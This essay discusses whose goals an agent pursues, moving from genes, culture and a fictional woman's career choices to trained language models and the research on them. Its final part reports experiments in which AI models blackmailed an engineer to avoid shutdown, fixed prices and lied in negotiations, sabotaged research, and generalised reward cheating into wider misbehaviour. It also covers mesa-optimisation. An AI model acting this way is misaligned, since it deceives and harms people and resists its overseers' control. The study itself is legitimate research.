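| The rule of copying successful people | Perhaps success that attracts new learners | Sometimes, to work out which rules will spread | No |
| Marta | None as a whole person, though her organs and some of her habits have functions | Yes | Yes, when she considers what copying will achieve |

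A genome does not compare different ways of producing a trait and pick the best, even if, as some philosophers argue, genes represent the traits they help to build. If an agent is a system that selects what to do based on how it would affect the system's own goals, only Marta is an agent.

### What a gene or a culture "wants"

Biologists may describe an evolved organism as an agent, or they may describe natural selection itself as one, as when they say that Mother Nature chose a design. Okasha thinks the first is often justified and the second often causes confusion, according to *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name. Saying that modern culture "wants" people to have small families likewise treats a process as an agent.

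Even for organisms, Okasha requires what he calls unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its reproductive success. An ant that carries a certain liver fluke partly fails to meet this condition. Most of what the ant does helps it survive and reproduce, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where it may be eaten by a sheep, which the fluke has to enter to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed the ant climbs for its own benefit would misunderstand what it is doing.

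Dennett opens *Breaking the Spell* (2006) with this ant, and suggests that ideas can similarly lead people to act against their reproductive interests. Marta resembles the ant if we count only her descendants. But her studies, late marriage and small family may all serve the career she wants, in which case her goals are unified. They look divided only if we assume that reproduction is one of them. Okasha does not claim any direct connection between the unity of an evolved organism and the unity of a human agent. Marta can also stop copying the lawyer if she decides that she is giving up too much, whereas the fluke makes the ant climb however harmful the climb is to the ant.

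Wilson doubts that unity of purpose can settle who the agent is. People have many conflicting goals and are still agents, so unity comes in degrees. Conflict between genes doesn't force biologists to treat the genes as agents either. In one species of fire ant, workers that carry a particular gene variant kill queens that lack it, apparently recognising them by smell. A biologist could say that the variant is eliminating its rival, but could equally say that the workers are killing the queens. Similarly, we could say that the small-family habit is using Marta to spread, but it is simpler to say that she copied a woman she admired.

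The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith is more suspicious of such talk, which he connects with "Darwinian paranoia", a tendency to see hidden agendas behind evolved traits. According to *Agential thinking*, a paper on the dangers of this way of speaking, Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith gave no illuminating examples or extended argument. The case of small families gives Godfrey-Smith's worry some support. The equation for their spread uses only the birth rates and the chances of copying different people. Saying that the habit "wants" to spread adds no predictions, and makes it easy to imagine a schemer that doesn't exist.

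### Selectors that stand in for other selectors

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who taught Heyes, had a theory of how the layers fit together. A late version appeared in Evolution and Cognition (1997), in a paper Heyes helped edit after his death. Campbell held that all new knowledge begins with trials made without foresight, followed by the selection and retention of those that work. Natural selection does this slowly, through the life and death of organisms. Other processes are shortcuts. A blind man exploring a path with a cane can find a hole without falling into it, and a sighted woman can find it from a distance. Campbell called such processes vicarious selectors because they stand in for a harsher test. Each shortcut is a product of earlier selection and involves its own trials and selection.

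Natural selection shaped what people find rewarding, rewards help determine whom Marta admires, and her admiration determines whose habits she tries. She may also imagine a lawyer's life before choosing it, which is safer than trying every career. The preface to the same journal issue quotes Richerson and Boyd: "the rules of learning select behaviors on behalf of natural selection".

Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, discussed groups that borrow customs from more prosperous groups. Borrowing helps only if the customs contributed to the prosperity, and Campbell warned that copying those who seem successful can go wrong. Marta has the same problem, since she can't easily tell whether having a small family helped the lawyer's career or merely coincided with it.

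Campbell also warned that evolution can produce wisdom only about past worlds. A tendency to copy high-status people, for example, may have helped people reproduce in the past but may hinder reproduction now. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi (2016) combined data from 33 nonindustrial societies and found that men of higher status tended to have more children. This supports the claim about the past if the same pattern was usual then, but the data concern men, so they are weaker evidence about women like Marta.

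The phrase "on behalf of" makes it sound as if Marta were working for natural selection. *The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) objects that Campbell never explains what it is for one process to stand in for another, and argues that the explanation lies in how the process regulates a system's behaviour and internal state. This correction helps, because a selector that exists because it once favoured reproduction can still select for something else. Marta's behaviour is regulated by her own understanding of success. If she learned that she would have few great-grandchildren, she might not change her plans at all, but if she learned that the law was a dying profession, she probably would.

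Campbell thought that genetic competition had made people largely self-serving, and that moral traditions had evolved to hold this in check. These traditions might be wiser than anyone who passed them on, because hundreds of generations had tested them, so he did not conclude that people should trust their own judgement over inherited traditions. But he acknowledged that a society cannot tell the useful parts of a tradition from the useless ones as it hands them down. In his later paper, he added that the group that carries a tradition also shapes it. Just as a mosaic of a street depends partly on the colours and sizes of the available stones, a group's beliefs depend partly on what holds the group together. Marta's profession might honour long hours because they produce good legal work, or because shared hardship makes lawyers loyal to their firms.

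### Siding against genes and culture

Dennett puts more emphasis on what people can do with their cultural inheritance. "Gregorian creatures", named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, are at the top of his tower of methods for testing possibilities. They think with tools borrowed from their culture, above all words. Gregory's example was a pair of scissors, which takes intelligence to invent and gives everyone who picks it up an ability that few could have devised alone. Marta's borrowed tools include calendars, arithmetic and the idea of a career.

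Marta doesn't need to know why these tools work. Dennett argues that there can be good reasons for a behaviour that nobody has in mind. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing other eggs out of the nest, but it need not understand this. Marta may likewise follow a good rule for choosing whom to copy without knowing what makes it good. Unlike the chick, she can use language to ask for the reason, and can drop the rule if the answer is poor.

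Dennett considers this a difference of degree, because he sees no sharp line between really having goals and behaving as if one had them. Okasha thinks Dennett may be right, but that there are still clear cases of each. Some *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey and appear to plan the route in advance, but experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. If Marta compares several careers, asks people about each and revises her plan, no rule that simple will predict what she does.

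In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich takes up Richard Dawkins's image of organisms as robots that genes have built for their own survival, and argues that humans are robots that can rebel. People do so when they use contraception, which lets them enjoy sex without reproducing, even though the pleasure of sex evolved because it led to reproduction. Stanovich thinks people should be as wary of memes as of genes. Memes are Dawkins's word for ideas and habits that spread by copying. A meme can spread without benefiting the person who holds it, so Stanovich suggests rules for deciding which ones to accept, such as avoiding memes that resist evaluation and avoiding desires that would rule out many other ways of living later.

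On this view, Marta should not have a large family just because evolution favoured people who did, or a small one just because admired people have them. She should ask whether she would still want the lawyer's life if she knew what she would give up for it. She might decide to keep it, since Stanovich objects to unexamined goals, not to small families. Campbell asks psychologists to respect traditions they don't yet understand, while Stanovich asks people to question their own. Their advice conflicts most when a tradition is useful for reasons nobody can state.

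A harder problem is that the standards Marta judges by also came from her genes and culture. If she rejects one meme, she relies on others to do it. Stanovich answers with the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the rest. Similarly, Marta can question any of her goals, but never all of them at once. This shows that she can revise what she inherited, but not that she could ever judge it by standards independent of it.

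### Goals that people share

Marta may not be choosing alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) that humans differ from other apes in forming shared goals. Two people carrying a table adjust to each other, and both understand that they are carrying it together. In larger groups, people also hold themselves to common norms, such as what a good lawyer or mother should do.

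Katharina Hamann, Felix Warneken and Tomasello (2012) tested such commitments with 48 children aged two and a half or three and a half. Pairs of children operated an apparatus together, and one child got her reward early. The older children usually kept working until their partner had a reward too, but the younger ones did not. The older children were less helpful when the pair had not been working together, so general kindness does not fully explain the result.

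If Marta and her husband agree to have one child, the goal belongs to both of them. They can remind each other of it, divide the work and reconsider it together. A law firm can also have goals in roughly this sense, because its members meet, make plans and change them. But this doesn't make culture as a whole an agent. The women who spread the habit of having small families may never have met, and they need not share an aim. Tomasello's argument therefore adds couples, teams and organisations to the possible agents, but not the process by which customs become more or less common.

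Tomasello attributes this ability much more to genetic evolution than Heyes does. Which of them is right does not affect who has the shared goal.

### Human agency without a designer

Heyes writes that gadgets such as imitation and mindreading are "the products of human rather than genetic agency", and in the same sentence that human minds did not design them. If agency means aiming at a result, this seems contradictory, because it is unclear what human agency contributed to gadgets that nobody aimed to produce.

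In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, Heyes (2019) accepts that she would have to give design a larger role if people had created lessons specifically to establish these abilities, and if the lessons worked. People have created some, such as those in the 1999 guide *Teaching Children with Autism to Mind-Read*, by Patricia Howlin, Simon Baron-Cohen and Julie Hadwin. Such lessons have had limited success outside the situations in which children practise them, and they are far too recent to explain why most people can mindread, but they show that this kind of design is possible.

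Her statement makes most sense if we separate what people did from what they intended. The eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Ferguson described institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". For example, people who each want to cross a field together make a path that none of them planned. Parents who talk to a child about a lost toy may want only to comfort the child, yet many such conversations could teach the child to think about beliefs. Human agency would then produce the gadget through many small actions, each with its own goal.

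"Genetic agency" can't mean the same thing, because genes have no goals of this kind, so the sentence contrasts people's real agency with a metaphor. Heyes's wider theory, which draws on Millikan's work, offers a clearer contrast, between genetic and cultural inheritance as sources of useful design. Knowing where a mechanism's design came from doesn't tell us what a person will use it for, just as knowing who invented the alphabet doesn't tell us what Marta will write.

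### Does a third layer dissolve the agent?

Marta got some of her desires from her genes and others from her culture. She also learned from her culture how to choose between them, and how to think of herself as someone who chooses. There may seem to be nothing left for her to contribute. Susan Blackmore accepts this conclusion in *The Meme Machine* (1999), arguing that the self is an illusion, a collection of memes that spread more easily because people defend them as their own opinions.

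This argument moves too quickly from where a goal came from to whose goal it is. It also doesn't depend on culture as a third layer. A rat gets its preferences from its genes and its experience, and if having outside sources were enough to stop something from being an agent, those two would be enough. Culture does make the worry more serious in one way, because it shapes both people's goals and the standards by which they judge them. But those standards still guide Marta's choices, and she can use some of them to criticise others.

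One way to identify the owner of a goal is to block the usual route to it and see who or what looks for another. If the firm that Marta hoped to join closes, she applies to another, retrains or moves to a different city, and in this sense the goal is hers. If people stop admiring lawyers, the small-family habit may spread less, but nothing in the cultural process searches for a new way to spread it. Nor does a gene variant search for a new way to spread when it becomes rarer because its bearers have few children.

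Explaining how Marta acquired this ability does not take it away. *Biological agency* doubts that evolutionary biologists need a concept of agency, and rejects the claim that ordinary mechanisms and natural selection can't explain what organisms do. Marta can have goals even if both points are right. As Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) puts it, we wouldn't say that your atoms or your genes made your coffee this morning, because you did. The same article reports that the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell does not regard agency as all-or-nothing. That fits Marta, whose choice of career is more fully her own if she has seen other ways to live and could have taken one of them.

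Sometimes another agent is involved. Suppose a senior partner at Marta's firm wants to keep her working, and assures her that she will easily be able to have children at forty-five. The partner has a represented goal and has chosen to mislead her as a means to it. Marta is still pursuing her own goals, but she is acting on false information and partly to the partner's benefit. Advertisers and governments can also spread customs on purpose. In such cases it makes sense to ask who wanted the result, and the answer is a person or an organisation.

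The outcome may also be one that nobody wanted. Marta might keep putting off a second child for one more year until it is too late. To explain why she has one child, we would need to know about legal training, the woman she admired and how fertility declines with age, but we would not need to find anyone, including Marta, who had aimed for her to have only one.

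## Whose goals a model trained on human culture pursues

A couple who choose not to have children are pursuing a goal that natural selection would not have favoured, using brains that natural selection built. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked whether something similar could happen when people train a neural network. They separate a system's purpose, which is what something else optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, because a person searched through possible designs for one that would. The cap has no goal, because it doesn't search for anything itself.

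### An optimiser that produces an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through options, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. This resembles the strictest of the three senses in which Marta could have a goal. Training is also an optimiser, which they call the base optimiser, because it searches through possible weights for a network. If training produces a network that does its own searching, that network is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser".

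A trained network can have a different objective from the one its training rewarded. Suppose that training rewards a network for reaching the door of a maze, and that all the doors in training are red. A network that aims for doors and a network that aims for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first network still goes to the door, while the second goes to the furniture and may be very good at finding it. The reward can't correct this because training has ended.

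We can't tell whether a network is a learned optimiser by watching it succeed, because the definition concerns what happens inside it. It might only have learned behaviours that work well together, much as a plant grows towards light without planning to. Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate learned optimisation, but called the comparison only an "evocative analogy".

### What human evolution can predict

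Others have relied on the analogy more heavily, arguing that humans suddenly became far more capable than other animals and stopped serving the "objective" of evolution, so AI systems may make a similar leap and stop serving their developers' objectives. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejected this argument because of culture's role in the human leap.

Pope reasons that most of what an animal learns dies with it, so only genetic change accumulates. Human culture removed this bottleneck. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one in 10,000 of these adds something lasting to culture, culture takes more than 100,000 steps for each generation of genetic change. In Pope's view, AI training has no comparable bottleneck whose removal could cause a sudden leap, because developers put most of their computing power into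 training one large model directly rather than training billions of learners and discarding what each has learned.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied that the bottleneck was never complete. Animals also affect the next generation through teaching, hormones in the womb and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Pope therefore has to explain why other species didn't pass on much more information, if doing so was useful and they already had ways to do it. Perhaps fire, cooperation or symbolic language first made it worthwhile. Kulveit also suggested that cultural evolution may have begun when people came across a few particular ideas, which would make a sudden leap more likely than a gradual increase in how much each generation passed on.

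Pope's figures show that culture could be fast, but one adjustment in a brain is not the same amount of progress as one generation of genetic selection. Some of Kulveit's examples are also weaker than others. A beaver dam helps the next generation without teaching it anything, and mirror neurons may be a product of learning. Kulveit's main point still holds. If we don't know what caused the human leap, we can't rule out a similar one in AI on the grounds that its cause is missing. But not knowing the cause is no reason to expect a leap either.

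The claim that AI has no matching bottleneck is also too strong. As Kulveit notes, GPT-4 could learn something in one conversation but not retain it in the next. Developers can work around this limit by saving notes for the model or training on its conversations, so they might still gain a lot by passing on more of what models learn while in use.

Pope's separate argument about goals is that each person's brain learns its values afresh from the world around it, so people today did not learn theirs in the Stone Age and carry them into cities. Marta's wish for a career is therefore not an old goal misfiring in a new environment, as happened in the maze with blue doors. This is a good reason not to treat small families as evidence that trained goals fail in new situations, but it does not show that a model's goals will hold up in them. Researchers have to test that on models.

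### Text full of other people's goals

The maze network starts with no goals and can acquire them only through reward. A language model first learns to predict text written by people with goals, often about characters with goals. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. To produce this, it has to represent what each character wants, but predicting the next word does not require it to want either of them to get the job.

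Human culture thus gives a model many goals, and methods for pursuing them, before the model is rewarded for completing tasks. Cultural selection has also affected which goals are common in the training text. Stories about machines that turn on their makers have spread because people enjoy them or find them instructive, not because anyone thought they would be good examples for machines. When a developer trains a model to answer as an AI assistant, part of what the model has already learned about how an AI behaves comes from these stories.

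The developer chooses the prediction objective, but millions of writers, each with their own aims, wrote the text the model learns to predict. The model could acquire a goal that training rewarded, a goal from a character in that text, or a mixture of the two. It could also have no goal of its own and merely help other people pursue theirs.

### The case for a technology

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues defend the last of these possibilities in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which compares large models to writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from, and with the workers who rated its answers. Similarly, a market price summarises what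 huge numbers of people know and want, although the market has no goals of its own.

In *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to expect large models to turn into agents with motives of their own. They explain that the models seem like agents because people have long passed on information through invented characters such as Anansi and Peter Rabbit, and often talk about states and markets as if these had intentions.

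Farrell and colleagues say that real agents perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their ideas in light of new evidence, and come up with new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do this in principle, but claim that large models don't and that making them bigger won't change this.

The comparison with a library is convincing for a base model that only continues text, but less so for a model that acts. A coding assistant looks through files for information it needs, runs a program, and tries something else if the program fails. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. A library may contain everything the model knows about price-fixing, but it does not act on that information.

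Both descriptions can be true. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, also call AI a cultural and social technology, yet describe the same model as both a tool for studying culture and "a new actor rewriting it". An actor in this sense need not have goals, since a flood can also change a culture. But a system's origin in culture does not rule out goals either, since Marta shares that origin and has goals.

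### Imitation and innovation

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) investigated what a learner can get from culture alone. They argue that imitation passes on what others have discovered, while innovation requires contact with the world. In one of their tests, participants had to choose an object to help them hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options were a coffee lid (which people associate with such cups), a plant pot (which would work) and a succulent (which is irrelevant). Across problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the object that would work 85 per cent of the time, and adults did so 96 per cent of the time. Language models of the time were almost as good as people at identifying which objects go together, but much worse at finding the useful substitute.

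Another test used a machine that lit up when certain blocks, called "blickets", were on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets by trying them. The models received verbal descriptions of the children's observations and struggled to draw the right conclusions. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because they couldn't choose what to try next.

These results describe models from 2023 and can't support a general claim that language models only imitate. A model that solves a previously unsolved mathematical problem, for example, can't have copied the answer from a text. Marks and colleagues also cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities rather than just reveal ones they already had. But other models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, so practice doesn't always have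 this effect.

A new proof is an innovation, but it doesn't show that imitation alone is enough to produce one. Reinforcement learning also lets a model learn from whether its attempts succeed, not only from what people have written. The experiments on reasoning habits suggest that text can supply methods that the model then improves through practice. Proving a theorem also takes a different ability from working out how an unfamiliar machine behaves by handling it.

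A new proof does not show whose goal the model was pursuing. A person can make a discovery while working on a problem an employer chose, and natural selection produced wings without having a goal. To find out whose goal it was, we need to know what the model does when its instructions or rewards change, or when something blocks its usual method.

### Characters and whatever plays them

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing a guessing game says it has thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the player asks for the object several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different one each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. A person would have had one object in mind from the start, whereas the model only has to continue the part of someone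 who does.

Marks and colleagues develop this into a theory of training, in which a model learns from text to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. We can reasonably talk about the Assistant's goals as we would about David's, without saying that the network producing the words has any goals.

In one demonstration, researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which were about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips. This is a stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI, and the model's later training probably never rewarded it. The model was probably continuing the text as a familiar character from that writing would. The demonstration does not show that it had been hiding such a goal beforehand.

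If the Assistant has goals, the network might still have others. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities:

| View | What the network is like | Where goals could be |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral simulator | Only in the characters |
| Router | A simulator with a simple mechanism for switching characters | In the characters and, to a limited extent, in the switching |
| Masked "shoggoth" (an alien creature from fiction) | An agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own | In the network itself |

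A network that switches between characters could deceive people even if every character were honest. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about those up to 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and Bob whenever someone asks about those Olympics. Bob's denial would be sincere, but the network as a whole would be withholding information it has.

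Outside conversations, the network usually shows no sign of a hidden agent. When a request for a poem about cats lacked the usual dialogue format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as a line in a computer file and continued the file. This is hard to explain if an agent with stable plans is always operating behind the Assistant.

Another experiment complicates the neutral-simulator view. In the prompt, a coin toss would decide whether the user gave the AI a harmless probability problem or asked it to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's words and say how the coin had landed. It gave the result that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the tasks it preferred, whereas its base model usually gave the two sides about even odds. Later training had therefore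 produced a preference that also affected what the model wrote as the user. The network might have acquired the preference itself, or the Assistant's traits might have leaked into the other characters the network plays.

Networks can learn to pursue objectives without human characters to draw on. Some started with random weights and learned to play chess and Go better than any person by playing against themselves. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse characters because doing so is an easy way to perform well in later training, but they accept that a lot more reinforcement learning could produce a different kind of goal.

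### Changing the text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's behaviour comes from text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only that text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text without the documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, which made up about 9 per cent of the total. They trained two more on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

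The researchers then gave each model situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it went against what the people in charge of the AI would want. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not in others:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
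|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, with extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the examples did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. With two options, a model choosing at random would be misaligned half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent may reflect random choice more than misaligned goals. The extra bad examples also made no difference in the other situations. Removing documents about AI helped, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable ones.

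Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training to act as assistants. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model with ordinary text. But the model with extra bad examples now did better than the one with ordinary text, so models don't simply copy whichever kind of AI appears most often in their training text. Perhaps the extra examples of bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to suppress in later training.

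Choosing an answer is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained it on about 230,000 of the same documents between the first stage of training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the good and bad documents had the expected effects, though smaller ones. In most tests of conversation, however, the two sets had similar effects, and both left the model at least as well behaved as one given no extra documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three models were about the same.

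Documents that explain why an AI should behave in a certain way may have more effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different documents about its supposed values. In one set, the model preferred cream cheese to Brie because it liked affordable things, and in the other because it liked American things. Both copies then learned from the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American political opinions.

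The documents might have had these effects without the cheese. The test is whether the conversations change a model more if it has read the documents. If *T* is how strongly a model shows the trait, the extra effect of the combination is

[*T*(both) − *T*(documents only)] − [*T*(conversations only) − *T*(neither)]

Suppose the four scores are 62, 60, 52 and 50. The model with both kinds of training scores highest, but the result is (62 − 60) − (52 − 50), or zero, so the documents did not change what it learned from the conversations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the experiment with six models. The documents clearly influenced the models directly, but the evidence for the extra effect was only weak.

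Li and colleagues had more practical success with a test in which a model managing a company's email learned that the company might replace it and could do harm to prevent this. They used documents on matters such as why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, followed by conversations that showed good behaviour. Together, these reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Without the documents, conversations that included written reasoning reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent.

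### Where did the blackmail come from?

In 2025 tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The models' safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap that the models filled with what they had learned from text. Nearly all of that safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the models had no tools.

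Kutasov and colleagues favour the third explanation. Behaviour improved during reinforcement learning, which would be odd if the rewards were causing the bad behaviour. It also improved when they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Unlike most of the effects OpenAI measured, these improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Perhaps they lasted because the documents described a whole character and the reasons behind it.

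According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic said publicly that it believed the behaviour first came from online writing in which AI is evil and wants to preserve itself. The experiments do not show this, because new stories can correct a fault that the old ones did not cause. A more direct test would be to remove only the stories about evil AI and run the same blackmail scenario. Tice and colleagues came closest to this, but with a much broader filter and a simpler test.

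### Changing the reward or the prompt

Other experiments keep the rewarded behaviour the same and change what it appears to mean. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that learned to cheat to earn rewards and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that ordinary safety training made such a model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. The wider misbehaviour disappeared if the model had first learned from documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad.

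Changing the prompt during training can have the same result. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes how models that cheated without permission during training developed a desire for world domination, but a model that researchers explicitly asked to cheat did not. The article compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. The model learned the particular trick from reward, but text and context strongly affected what else it learned.

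The prompt also matters after training, when the weights are fixed. In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues changed the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved fairly often as Claude, and much more often under other names. Its safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character. The goals we attribute to the model would therefore depend on which character we asked it to play.

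### From the source of a goal to its owner

None of these experiments varied text, reward and prompt independently in the same model. Researchers could do this by training four copies of a model, each with a different combination of stories, in which AIs either accept or resist being shut down, and rewards, which either depend on staying in operation or don't. They could then test each copy with and without an instruction to finish a task no matter what. If the copies resisted shutdown only when given that instruction, the goal would come mainly from the prompt. If only the copies trained on stories of resistance resisted, whatever their rewards and instructions, the goal would come mainly from the text. If resistance appeared only in certain combinations, no single source would explain it.

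Knowing where a model got a goal would not settle whose goal it is, just as Marta's ambition does not belong to the lawyer she got it from. The test that identified Marta's goals was to block the usual route and see who looked for another. When a coding assistant's first repair fails, the running system, with its prompt, tools and record of what has happened so far, tries a different one. The company that trained it does not step in, and the stored weights do nothing by themselves. In that limited sense, the running system is an agent and the goal is its own, even though it is also the user's.

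But the system may drop the goal as soon as the user deletes a sentence from the prompt. Marta's wish to be a lawyer lasts from day to day and affects what she does when nobody has given her a task. To find out whether a model has goals of its own in this fuller sense, researchers would have to look for aims that persist when they change its name, instructions and reward. The coin-toss experiment gave a small example, a preference for harmless work that appeared even when the model was writing someone else's lines.
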